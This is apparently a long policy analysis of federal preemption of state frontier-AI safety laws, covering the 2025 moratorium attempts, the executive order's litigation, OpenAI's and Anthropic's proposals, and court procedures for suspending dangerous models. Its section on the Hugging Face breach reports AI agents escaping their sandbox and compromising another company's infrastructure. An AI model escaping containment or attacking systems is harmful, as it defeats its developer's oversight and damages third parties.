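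Supporters also argue that AI development is interstate commerce. A developer cannot practically train one version of a frontier model for Californians and another for Texans, so a state that regulates training effectively regulates it for the whole country. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and this looks like an obvious case for using it.

Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, made the national security argument in July 2026. He wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that states should not be "making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country", and that federal experts with access to classified systems are better placed to carry out highly technical reviews. This is hard to dispute for some tests. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent, a tester has to know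 which missing details matter, and much of that knowledge is secret.

Competition with China makes any delay look more damaging. Trump's order made "global AI dominance" official policy. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, said in a Justice Department statement that success in the AI race "will depend on removing barriers to innovation and adoption".

These reasons are more persuasive together than separately. Massachusetts has about 2% of the American population. If its legislature requires outside evaluations every four months, developers will have to run them on models that the rest of the country uses too, and if an evaluation delays a release by a month, the whole country may wait. The other 98% of Americans did not elect that legislature, and Congress is the only one that answers to everyone affected.

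But this is an argument for a national law, and it does much less to justify overriding state laws without one. The security argument in particular depends on federal officials doing the reviews they are better equipped to do. In 2025, supporters of preemption wanted to stop the states before Congress had given any federal agency that job.

### The attempts of 2025

Republicans first put a ban on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the budget package that carried much of Trump's domestic agenda. The original version would have lasted ten years, but a late Senate compromise shortened it to five, the length given in Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The consumer group Public Citizen calculated that the ban would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to self-driving cars.

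Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced the 99-to-1 vote that removed the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters of the ban such as Senator Ted Cruz voted for removal once the compromise collapsed. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic had lobbied members of Congress to reject the ban, which irritated White House officials.

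In the autumn, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. This attempt also failed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) counts two failures by the administration to get preemption into legislation that year. Both times, supporters tried to put the override in a bill about something else, and gave senators who wanted AI safety rules little reason to vote for it.

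Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. He instructed the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal law, or is otherwise unlawful. A president cannot repeal a state statute, and Baker Botts points out that the order does not itself preempt any state law.

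The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, as Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* explains. Trump also told agencies to consider making their grants conditional on a state not passing an AI law or, if it already had one, signing a binding agreement about it. He directed Commerce to withhold part of the largest sum involved, a $42.5 billion broadband programme, from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

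### What the executive order has achieved

The order has achieved fairly little in court. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In March, Axios' *AI+ Government* said the task force would probably challenge California's and New York's frontier safety laws first, but noted that Colorado's law was the only one Trump had mentioned by name.

The department started with Colorado, whose 2024 law required companies to disclose, report and prevent discrimination by algorithms used in decisions such as mortgage lending, university admissions and hiring. The law did not address catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI had already sued to block the law, and the department joined the case on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first use of litigation to limit state power over AI.

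The department's complaint relied entirely on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, not the commerce argument, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It alleged that the law in effect forced companies to discriminate by race and sex. Within days a magistrate judge approved a pause in the case, which xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly requested because legislators might change the law. Colorado had repealed the law by July. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration nevertheless put the repealed law at the centre of a new proposal against state AI rules it considered ideological.

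In August the department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation, and xAI argued that it violated free speech. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state" (quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). The ruling leaves open whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

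Neither case tested the claim that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that claim harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. AI companies could reply that a farmer can raise some pigs to Californian standards and sell the rest elsewhere, while a developer cannot train part of a model to Californian standards. The difference is real, but a court might not find it decisive. Congress does not face this problem, because nobody seriously doubts its power to regulate frontier model development.

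The threat to withhold money has also met resistance. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately opposed the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws.

Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Their bills had become narrower, but Levy attributed this to governors, who had vetoed or derailed broader measures as too burdensome for the industry. The threat of losing federal money may also have influenced some governors, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

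The White House's position has also moved. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI describes a remarkable shift after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented hacking abilities. He writes that officials had previously spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. But Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) still described the White House in June as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

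### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI also wanted a single national rule, but it proposed that states first develop a common legal framework, which Congress would then adopt for the whole country. OpenAI calls this reverse federalism. Its proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), appeared on 2 June, the day after Trump signed a separate order on AI security. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that published a marked-up commentary on the proposal, noted that it came out alongside the Great American AI Act draft and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

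The blueprint would require developers to evaluate and reduce severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect unreleased model weights and hire an independent auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would eventually evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. It would also certify outside technical assessors and set standards for them.

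Once this framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". This override is probably wider than the one in Anthropic's leaked draft, which listed subjects such as disclosure and incident reporting. A state rule on securing model weights, or on a developer's ability to shut down a model, plainly regulates frontier safety risks but might fall outside Anthropic's list. OpenAI would leave states free to legislate on youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education.

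OpenAI offered stronger outside checks in return than Anthropic did. CAISI would have the power to set standards and certify assessors, which Commerce lacked under the leaked draft. This largely addresses Bullock's worry about lenient evaluators.

Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws, which Lehane wrote could create "a de facto national standard". He wrote that these laws should share published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, and warned that additions would lead to "policy creep". OpenAI's objection to the Massachusetts evaluation rules fits this strategy, since those rules would require the kind of technical review that Lehane wanted to leave to federal experts.

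The audits are an awkward example for OpenAI. Illinois required them after California and New York had dropped similar ideas, and OpenAI now treats them as part of the consensus that Congress should adopt. If Illinois had copied the other two states, audits would probably not be in the blueprint. OpenAI praises states as "laboratories of democracy", which is hard to reconcile with asking them to stop experimenting just after an experiment it liked.

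The strategy also weakens the argument for preemption, because states that copy one another have already removed most of the differences between their laws. An override would then mainly prevent future differences, which is a smaller benefit than sparing companies fifty incompatible laws. OpenAI could reasonably say that this is still worth doing, because states can diverge at any time and companies want to know which rules will apply in three years.

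### The argument against any ceiling

Many state legislators object to federal ceilings in principle. In May 2025 Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus attacked the moratorium in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025). They adapted the article from an open letter whose co-signers included Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the Colorado discrimination law, and James Maroney of Connecticut. When the Great American AI Act draft proposed a three-year freeze on state rules about AI development, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to AI Brief's *Trahan faces backlash over federal AI regulation draft* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state leaders feared losing the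 ability to limit AI's worst effects.

Opponents object first that a ceiling would transfer frontier safety lawmaking from the states to Congress, which has been slower to act. Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI and has yet to pass a frontier safety law, while three states enacted such laws in less than a year. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in a statement carried by ArcaMax. He objected that the June House draft turned a floor into a ceiling, which would prevent state lawmakers from responding to new harms from a fast-moving technology.

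States also answer to the people who get hurt. If a classmate uses an app to make a fake nude picture of a Minnesota teenager, her parents can call a state legislator who represents tens of thousands of people, or complain to the state's elected attorney general. A member of Congress represents far more people and has much more national business to handle. If a federal agency loses interest in enforcing a law, a state with its own law can still act.

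This position has Republican support too. Blackburn led the fight against the moratorium in the Senate, and some Republicans in Trump's movement opposed the executive order. Axios reported in March that a letter from Republican state lawmakers had put them at odds with the White House, and that one lawmaker in Ohio was still preparing his own AI bill. Conservatives who believe states should govern themselves have a reason to dislike a federal ban on state laws, even if they would have voted against many of those laws.

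The argument about local harms doesn't apply well to the laws that Anthropic's draft would have displaced. Those laws deal only with catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and the victims of an attack made possible by a California company's model could be anywhere. California would still have a stake, since its emergency services would have to respond to an attack within the state. But every other state has the same stake, which is roughly why the other camp considers the problem national.

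The argument about speed is much stronger here, because frontier AI changes quickly. Speed does have a downside. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 and repealed it two years later, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act before any company had to comply with it. Supporters of preemption can cite both as evidence that states legislate carelessly. But both states corrected themselves without help from Congress, whereas a mistake in a federal ceiling would last until Congress fixed it.

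Refusing every ceiling could also prevent Congress from passing anything, since senators who want preemption could filibuster a bill without it. That risk matters less to people who think the state laws already do most of what is useful, because they can wait for a federal floor. Anyone who thinks only the federal government can properly test whether a model helps with weapons should be more willing to accept a ceiling in exchange for a federal law. The three state laws don't require anybody to run such a test.

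### Are there fifty rulebooks?

Three laws cover frontier safety, and they are mostly the same. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, groups all three around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table shows how much separate work they create for a large developer.

| Task | How far one piece of work covers all three states |
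|---|---|
| Safety framework | One document, with small adjustments |
| Transparency report for a new model | One document |
| Incident report | One report by the shortest deadline, sent to each state |
| Summary of risks from internal use | One summary, sent to each state |
| Annual audit | Illinois only, from 2028 |
| Ownership filing | New York every two years, Illinois every year |

Suppose a developer confirms on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its models has caused a reportable incident, and nobody is in immediate danger. New York and Illinois require a report by Thursday morning, and California requires one by 16 March. The developer writes one report and sends it to all three states by Thursday morning. Having three laws instead of one adds some checking by lawyers and a few more recipients for the report.

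None of the main duties would force a company to break one state's law to obey another's. Where one law is stricter, a company that meets it also satisfies the others. The cost of compliance therefore depends mostly on the strictest state's law and only slightly on the number of states.

OpenAI, which has to comply with these laws, largely agrees that they are similar. Its blueprint describes them as harmonised, with "common requirements" and a meaningful consensus about the core of frontier AI governance. This is useful evidence because a company that wants preemption has an incentive to emphasise the differences. Lehane warned that a patchwork would confuse consumers and divert money from safety, especially at start-ups, but he gave no figure for the cost and was writing about what might happen if states stopped aligning.

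The worry about start-ups is weak for these three laws because of their revenue and computing thresholds. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under any of them.

Differences between state laws could become more serious. New York's new office can add reporting requirements, and Massachusetts may require evaluations that no other state does. Laws could also contradict each other if one state ordered developers to publish their full test results for biological risk and another banned publishing anything that might help an attacker. Current laws avoid this conflict by letting companies redact sensitive details, but future laws might not.

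Supporters of uniformity would therefore do better to argue that one strict state can set policy for the whole country. That is largely true of frontier AI, even without fifty different laws. But it is less obvious that this is wasteful. If Massachusetts makes developers test their models more often, people in Ohio get the benefit of the tests as well as any delay, and whether they are better off depends on how good the tests are.

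The patchwork argument is more convincing for AI law in general. The 200 or more laws that the moratorium would have blocked cover dozens of activities, and many apply to ordinary businesses that use AI. A company that sells hiring software in thirty states could easily face incompatible definitions of discrimination. But neither Anthropic's draft nor OpenAI's blueprint would help that company much, because both are about frontier safety.

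### The leaked draft and the two camps

Anthropic's draft therefore gave supporters of broad preemption little. It would have left in force the Minnesota ban that the Justice Department opposed in court, and it would have let other states pass discrimination laws like the one Colorado had already repealed. It would also have required large developers to undergo evaluations twice a year, although Trump had asked for a "minimally burdensome" framework. The administration's stated aim was to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but the draft would have preempted the laws that were most alike and kept those that varied more. Still, the White House had spent months attacking state safety laws and might have been glad to see them preempted.

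Legislators who reject any federal ceiling on state law had a simpler reason to oppose the draft, which set one. Alex Bores was among its critics, and it would have displaced most of what his RAISE Act does. The 200 legislators who wrote to Congress in June were objecting to a different bill, but they asked Congress to remove preemption altogether, so they seem unlikely to accept Anthropic's version. Adding standards for evaluators would have satisfied some safety advocates but not these legislators. Amodei's later proposal for a federal floor comes much closer to what they want, provided its exceptions are small.

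The draft would have let state attorneys general keep their everyday work on consumer protection, privacy and child safety cases. But in California, New York and Illinois, they also enforce the main duties in the frontier laws, and the draft would have taken most of that role away.

The midterm elections strengthened the opponents of a federal ceiling without settling the argument. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory but thinks a federal standard could follow. Democrats are not united on preemption. Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated a draft that included it while her party's House leaders were preparing their own AI agenda. Broadband Breakfast suggested in June that the leaders might keep the two separate if they decided she had conceded too much.

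## Would the draft have made a dangerous model harder to stop?

The leaked draft would have given the Commerce Department a new power to ask a judge to suspend an AI model on the grounds that it might cause a catastrophe. But critics argued that a dangerous model would become harder to stop, because the legal test was hard to meet and the draft blocked other ways of stopping one. The draft would probably have made a model easier to stop in a clear emergency if Commerce wanted to act. It would have made a model harder to stop if Commerce did not want to act, or if the danger was catastrophic but not yet imminent.

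### From a warning to a court order

Commerce would usually have learned of a danger from an outside evaluator, who had to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Commerce could not then suspend the model on its own. According to Hashim, it had to petition a federal court with a detailed case separate from anything the evaluator had said. Only the federal district court in Washington could hear the petition. Rijo reported that this court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days, though some details in the draft, including time limits, were still bracketed or blank.

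Suppose an evaluator finishes its work on Monday 1 March 2027 and concludes that a model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. Its report reaches Commerce by Thursday 4 March. Commerce spends a week preparing its case and files on 11 March. The judge hears both sides and suspends the model on 18 March. The suspension ends on 2 May unless the court extends it. The developer could lawfully keep offering the model for the two weeks between the evaluator's report and the judge's order.

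The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. This would have hurt the government less than it seems, because anyone who asks a court for an injunction normally has to prove the facts, and since *Loper Bright* in 2024 federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A judge could also still find an evaluator's report convincing. The phrase would have mattered most for predictions, which would make up most of the government's case if nobody had misused the model yet. Judges often give weight to the government's view of future threats to national security, and the draft would have discouraged them from doing so.

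The draft also required the judge to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected, in a post that Hashim cited, that it did not mention the harm the public might suffer without the order. Judges ordinarily weigh the harm on both sides before granting an injunction, and no judge would forget the danger, because Commerce would have to prove an imminent risk of mass casualties to win. Still, a statute that lists only the harm from an order gives the developer's lawyers something to cite in a close case. The drafters could have fixed this by adding a clause about the harm from refusing one.

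### How large the danger had to be, and how soon

Commerce could have gone to court only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Cimino defended the threshold by pointing out that it came from California law. He was right about the numbers, but the California law, SB 53, uses them to define which risks a developer must assess and write about, so a company whose model poses only smaller risks has less to publish. The draft would have used them to determine when the government could step in. Even if Commerce could show that a model was likely to cause 30 deaths and $200 million in damage, it could not have used its new power. Cimino did accept, in the statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, that it was "probably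 time to re-evaluate thresholds".

California's law also requires a risk to be foreseeable and material. The draft required it to be imminent, which is harder to show, particularly for biological weapons. An attacker who gets useful instructions from a model may still need months to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. The developer would argue that nothing is about to happen. Commerce would reply that the danger begins on the day of release, because nobody can take the instructions back from people who have read them.

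Commerce would have had a respectable precedent in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about a federal hazardous-waste law. The Supreme Court accepted that a danger can be imminent if the threat exists now, even if people feel its effects later. But that law covers waste that "may present" an imminent danger, which is looser than the draft's reported wording.

Anthropic's June framework would have avoided the argument, because it did not require the risk to be imminent. It also covered AI-accelerated AI development, a danger that could grow for a long time before anyone could call it imminent.

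### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment for running them safely, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. LawAI (2026) described the breach as part of a wave of serious containment failures, including others disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute.

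The breach was clearly the kind of event the draft covered, since the agents evaded their developer's controls and attacked another company's computers, but it was much too small to qualify. According to Bot Mutiny, Politico found that none of the incidents reported that summer appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

The draft's test concerned future harm, so Commerce would not have had to wait for a billion-dollar loss. It could have argued that the same agents might escape again and do far more damage. But it would have had to persuade a judge that damage on that scale was foreseeable and imminent, while OpenAI's lawyers described the company's repairs to the sandbox. Commerce would probably have lost, and its lawyers would probably have advised it not to file.

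That might have been the right result in July, since the sandbox could have been as much at fault as the model. If the agents had escaped again a week later and got into an electricity network, Commerce would have had a much stronger case. But a regulator would like to act on the first escape, when it has had a warning and nobody has been badly hurt.

TechCrunch complained that the risks in the draft were "a little bit far afield" from the hacking incidents that worried the industry. The risks were much larger than those incidents, but of the same kind. Mowshowitz cited Hugging Face as an example that had strengthened the case for lower thresholds. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, speaking at an event about the failures in August, called for mandatory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents and "well-defined government response capabilities". The draft defined a response,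 but for events far larger than any that had prompted the discussion.

### What a state could do without the draft

None of the three state frontier laws lets an official suspend a model for being dangerous, so a state attorney general would have to rely on older law. The attorney general could ask a state court for an injunction, arguing that the model is a public nuisance or that its developer has broken a consumer protection statute.

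These suits have some advantages over the procedure in the draft. They require no minimum death toll, and any of the fifty state attorneys general can bring one without federal approval. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so they would find it hard to avoid an order from a judge there.

It is much less clear that an attorney general would win. Consumer protection law is mainly about deception and unfair dealing, so it fits a company that lied about its safety tests better than one that honestly released a dangerous product. Judges are usually reluctant to stop a nuisance that has not happened yet, and some resist extending the doctrine to products at all. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a large nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer. Hashim gave no example of a state court suspending a frontier model. States therefore stood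 to lose a power that existed in law but had not been tested.

### What the federal government had already done

Federal officials had already found ways to restrict models without a law written for the purpose. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, apparently because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no fixed threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have hurt its relationship with the administration. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

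Insurance Journal (2026) reported that President Trump's early June order on voluntary testing gave agencies up to 30 days to run cybersecurity tests on a model before its release to outside organisations. A developer whose model did badly in the tests could still have released it.

The government used much stronger powers on 12 June. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic then blocked both models for everyone. The Cato Institute objected that the administration had effectively forced the shutdown without explaining it publicly. Politico said the decision came out of "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and company executives.

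The directive therefore applied only to foreign users. Anthropic's way of complying also cut off Americans, presumably because an online service cannot reliably tell which of its users are foreign. A developer that could check nationality might have kept serving Americans, so export controls are an unreliable way to stop a model that is dangerous at home. But they are fast, because Commerce did not need a judge's permission and Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the court review that other agency decisions face. The administration later lifted the controls.

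### Would the draft have limited those powers?

Cimino wrote that the blocking procedure did not replace the government's "other national security authorities or export controls", and that the risk threshold did not restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. These statements are hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on suspensions by any other US "department, agency, or officer", a phrase Politico quoted from the draft.

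Cimino is probably right about export controls. Commerce administers most of them, and a ban on action by other departments does not obviously apply to Commerce. Also, an export order forbids sending something abroad, which is legally different from suspending a model, even if the two had the same effect in June.

His claim is weaker for the rest of the government. If the Defense Department used a general emergency power to order a model offline, the quoted words would seem to forbid the order, unless another part of the draft made an exception for national security. Cimino's statement suggests he believed that the draft contained such an exception, or that the drafters intended one, but he did not quote it.

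Even with an exception, a developer could have argued that Congress had laid down the proper way to suspend a model. Courts often treat a detailed procedure as a limit on more general powers over the same subject. The argument might have delayed a suspension by days, even if the government won.

Anthropic had an understandable reason to want such a limit. After the June directive, it wrote that governments should block models only through a fair and transparent process. Hashim thought the draft was clearly the work of a company protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. The dates fit this explanation. Amodei published the essay accompanying the June framework at most two days before the directive, and the draft, with its stricter test of imminence, came afterwards. But the drafters could also have taken the word from existing emergency statutes, which often use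 it.

| Way to stop a model | Without the draft | With the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce asks a federal court | No statute written for it | Possible for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State attorney general asks a state court | Possible under general law, but untested | Not over catastrophic risk, in Hashim's reading |
| Export controls | Commerce can act without a judge, against foreign access | Kept, according to Cimino |
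| Another federal agency orders a suspension | Depends on the agency's powers | Prohibited by the quoted text, unless an exception applied |
| Informal request from the White House | No legal force | Still no legal force |

### Testing Calvin's claim

Calvin wrote that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order blocking or restricting the development of frontier models. Whether he is right depends on how the new federal petition compares with the state suits that the draft reportedly ruled out. The survival of export controls does not rebut his claim, because the claim is about court orders.

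The model in the earlier example gives substantial help with a biological weapon. If Commerce wants to act and the judge accepts that the danger is imminent, the draft makes an order easier to get. It gives Commerce a statute that describes exactly this situation, so its lawyers do not have to persuade a state judge to apply nuisance law to software for the first time.

The administration might not want to act, perhaps because it favours the developer or fears falling behind China. In that case, under the draft, nobody else could have petitioned the federal court in Commerce's place, as far as the published descriptions show, and the states could not have stepped in. Under existing law, any state attorney general can at least try. Calvin is right about this case, and it is realistic. Transformer reported in the spring that figures in the Trump administration had regularly dismissed the idea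 of regulating AI at all.

He is also right if the danger is catastrophic but not imminent. Commerce would not have met its own test for acting, and the bar on state action would still have applied, because it reportedly covered suspensions on the ground of catastrophic risk. Yet a state could perhaps have acted against a less dangerous model, such as one that threatened 30 people, because a danger of that size might not count as a catastrophic risk.

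Calvin's "likely" therefore seems fair if the main worry is an unwilling federal government or a slowly developing threat. It is too strong for emergencies when Commerce is ready to go to court. His claim also depends on the draft barring states as Hashim described. If it barred only federal agencies, as the words Politico quoted do, the draft would have added a way to get an order without removing the state suits, and Calvin would be wrong.

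### Emergencies in workplaces and chemical plants

Cimino wrote that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He did not claim that the draft had found the right balance. He wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can when a workplace or chemical poses an urgent danger.

Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the labour secretary can petition a federal district court to stop an imminently dangerous workplace practice. As in Anthropic's draft, an agency brings the case and a judge decides it. But the secretary has to show only a danger of death or serious physical harm, and one worker in a trench that is about to collapse is enough. The draft required more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

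Mowshowitz pointed out that the secretary can also get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer, which he described as taking the thing down and arguing about it later. Such an order lasts at most five days, so the employer soon gets a hearing. Cimino's example is therefore a better argument for changing the draft than for keeping it, because the law in that example allows faster action against a much smaller danger.

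Commerce might have been able to get a similar order under the general rules of federal courts, which let a judge issue an order lasting up to 14 days without notifying the other side if the harm would be immediate and irreparable. It is unclear whether the draft allowed this, because a judge could hardly give full weight to the harm to a developer and its users at a hearing the developer did not know about.

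Mowshowitz had a more basic objection to the comparison. He argued that weighing harms against benefits makes sense for workplaces and chemicals because they pose ordinary amounts of danger, but that frontier AI could cause mistakes nobody can undo, including a permanent loss of human control over the future.

Suppose, for illustration, that suspending a model for 45 days would cost its developer and customers $2 billion, and that leaving it available carries a 2% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll of leaving it available is 2,000 deaths. If the suspension is a mistake, the model comes back in May and the loss is mostly money. Most people would suspend the model first. A judge who must decide whether the attack is imminent, under a statute that mentions only the costs of suspension, might well refuse to suspend it.

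False alarms can do harm beyond lost revenue. Mowshowitz himself thought the first use of export controls against Fable 5 had permanently damaged America's relations with its allies and its technology's reputation for reliability. He also took the risk of abuse seriously, especially through threats. An agency that can shut down a company's main product on its own authority can use that threat to demand favours without issuing an order.

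He therefore wanted a formal mechanism under which the government could take a model down first and the developer could quickly challenge the decision in court. This keeps the judicial check that Anthropic wanted but moves it to after the suspension. The wait for a ruling would then hurt the developer, whereas under the draft it would have put the public at risk. For a danger that might be irreversible, Mowshowitz's sequence seems better, provided the court hearing comes within days.

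### Amodei's case for making agencies explain themselves

Amodei defended the general idea of going through a court in his December post, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation. He had observed that agencies that have to justify their decisions, for instance to a court, tend in practice to be stricter and more rigorous. Agencies with arbitrary power over releases often do not have to follow a disciplined process, he wrote, and so may approve models more leniently. He conceded that a requirement like this looks at first as if it protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and that a blanket power to block models sounds stricter.

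This argument has some merit, because an official who can decide a release with a phone call can approve a favoured company's model as easily as block a rival's. The June directive supports half of the argument, since the process was undisciplined but the result was strict. Amodei did not name an agency that had behaved as he described.

His argument also fits the draft badly, because it works best when an agency has to justify approving a model as well as blocking one. Under the draft, Commerce would have had to give a judge detailed reasons for stopping a model. It would have had no comparable duty to explain allowing a release, because developers did not need its approval. An official who wanted to avoid losing in court would therefore usually have done nothing.

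The workplace law that Cimino cited deals with this problem. If the labour secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order against an imminent danger, the workers at risk can ask a court to compel the secretary to act. A similar clause in Anthropic's draft could have let an evaluator go to court if Commerce ignored its warning, and would have made Commerce accountable for leaving a dangerous model in use.

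## Did other federal bills offer a better exchange?

Members of Congress wrote stronger federal rules than Anthropic's both before and after its draft leaked. The two texts that Obernolte and Trahan published in June and July 2026 would have overridden some state law in return. The three bills on offer in December would let states set stricter rules than Congress, so states would give up very little under any of them.

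### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text that also dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

The sections on frontier AI would have turned CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards office, into something close to a regulator. According to Bullock, CAISI would have left the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate. It would have received $100 million a year, licensed outside auditors of AI companies, written rules on their funding and conflicts of interest, and set minimum requirements for their work. Commerce could also have set the "minimum quality" of the safety frameworks that developers publish.

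This would have improved on state law. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. Commerce could have made xAI say more, which California has no realistic way to do.

Bullock also expected Illinois's audits to suffer from the race to leniency that he later predicted for Anthropic's draft. Under the Illinois statute, developers pay their own auditors, the requirements are vague, and no agency has explicit authority to make them more precise. This complicates the safety advocates' case, because one of the draft's main critics had a low opinion of the audits it would have displaced. He wanted better federal audits, and thought that only the federal government had the capacity to run them.

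The June draft would also have required reports of some incidents that state laws leave out. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require anyone to have been harmed. The company in the earlier example, which found that an intruder had copied its model, would probably have had to report the theft under this draft, though it has nothing to report under the three state laws.

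The federal rules had gaps too. Bullock pointed out that the draft protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. The draft also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. CAISI could fine a company for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but the company might have been free to ignore the auditor's advice.

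### What the June draft would have taken from the states

In return, the draft would have displaced for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development included choosing what to train a model to do, training it, and deciding before release whether it met safety thresholds. The draft exempted generally applicable laws. It also exempted activities after a model's release, though the wording was rather unclear.

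No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so it was unclear which state laws it would override. Bullock thought it was narrower than "relating to", which would override any state law connected to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates". That phrase, used in the federal law on spam email, overrides only state laws that name the subject.

He expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, as the Supreme Court had in its 2012 slaughterhouse case. California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the Court treated the ban as regulating slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Under that approach, a state that wanted to control how companies train models could not have avoided the freeze by banning the sale of models trained in some other way.

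On this reading, the draft would have displaced much more than the three frontier laws. Bullock's list of near-certain casualties includes:

- California's AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data
- Texas's TRAIGA, which among other things forbids developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material
- Colorado's SB 189, the milder replacement for its repealed law on algorithmic discrimination

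Idaho's law on child safety and chatbots might also have been preempted, because companies could realistically comply with it only by changing how they train their models. AB 2013 may be a closer case than Bullock suggests, since publishing a summary of training data is not training. But California could not have counted on winning that argument, and better federal rules on catastrophic risk would not have made up for losing a law on a different subject.

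Anthropic's leaked draft was much narrower, and AB 2013 would probably have survived it.

### Bullock's verdict on the June draft

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but "net-negative" as written. He worried less about existing state laws than about those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks would be harder to deny and legislators might accept rules that were unrealistic in 2026. He feared that Congress would lock in a good but inadequate framework indefinitely.

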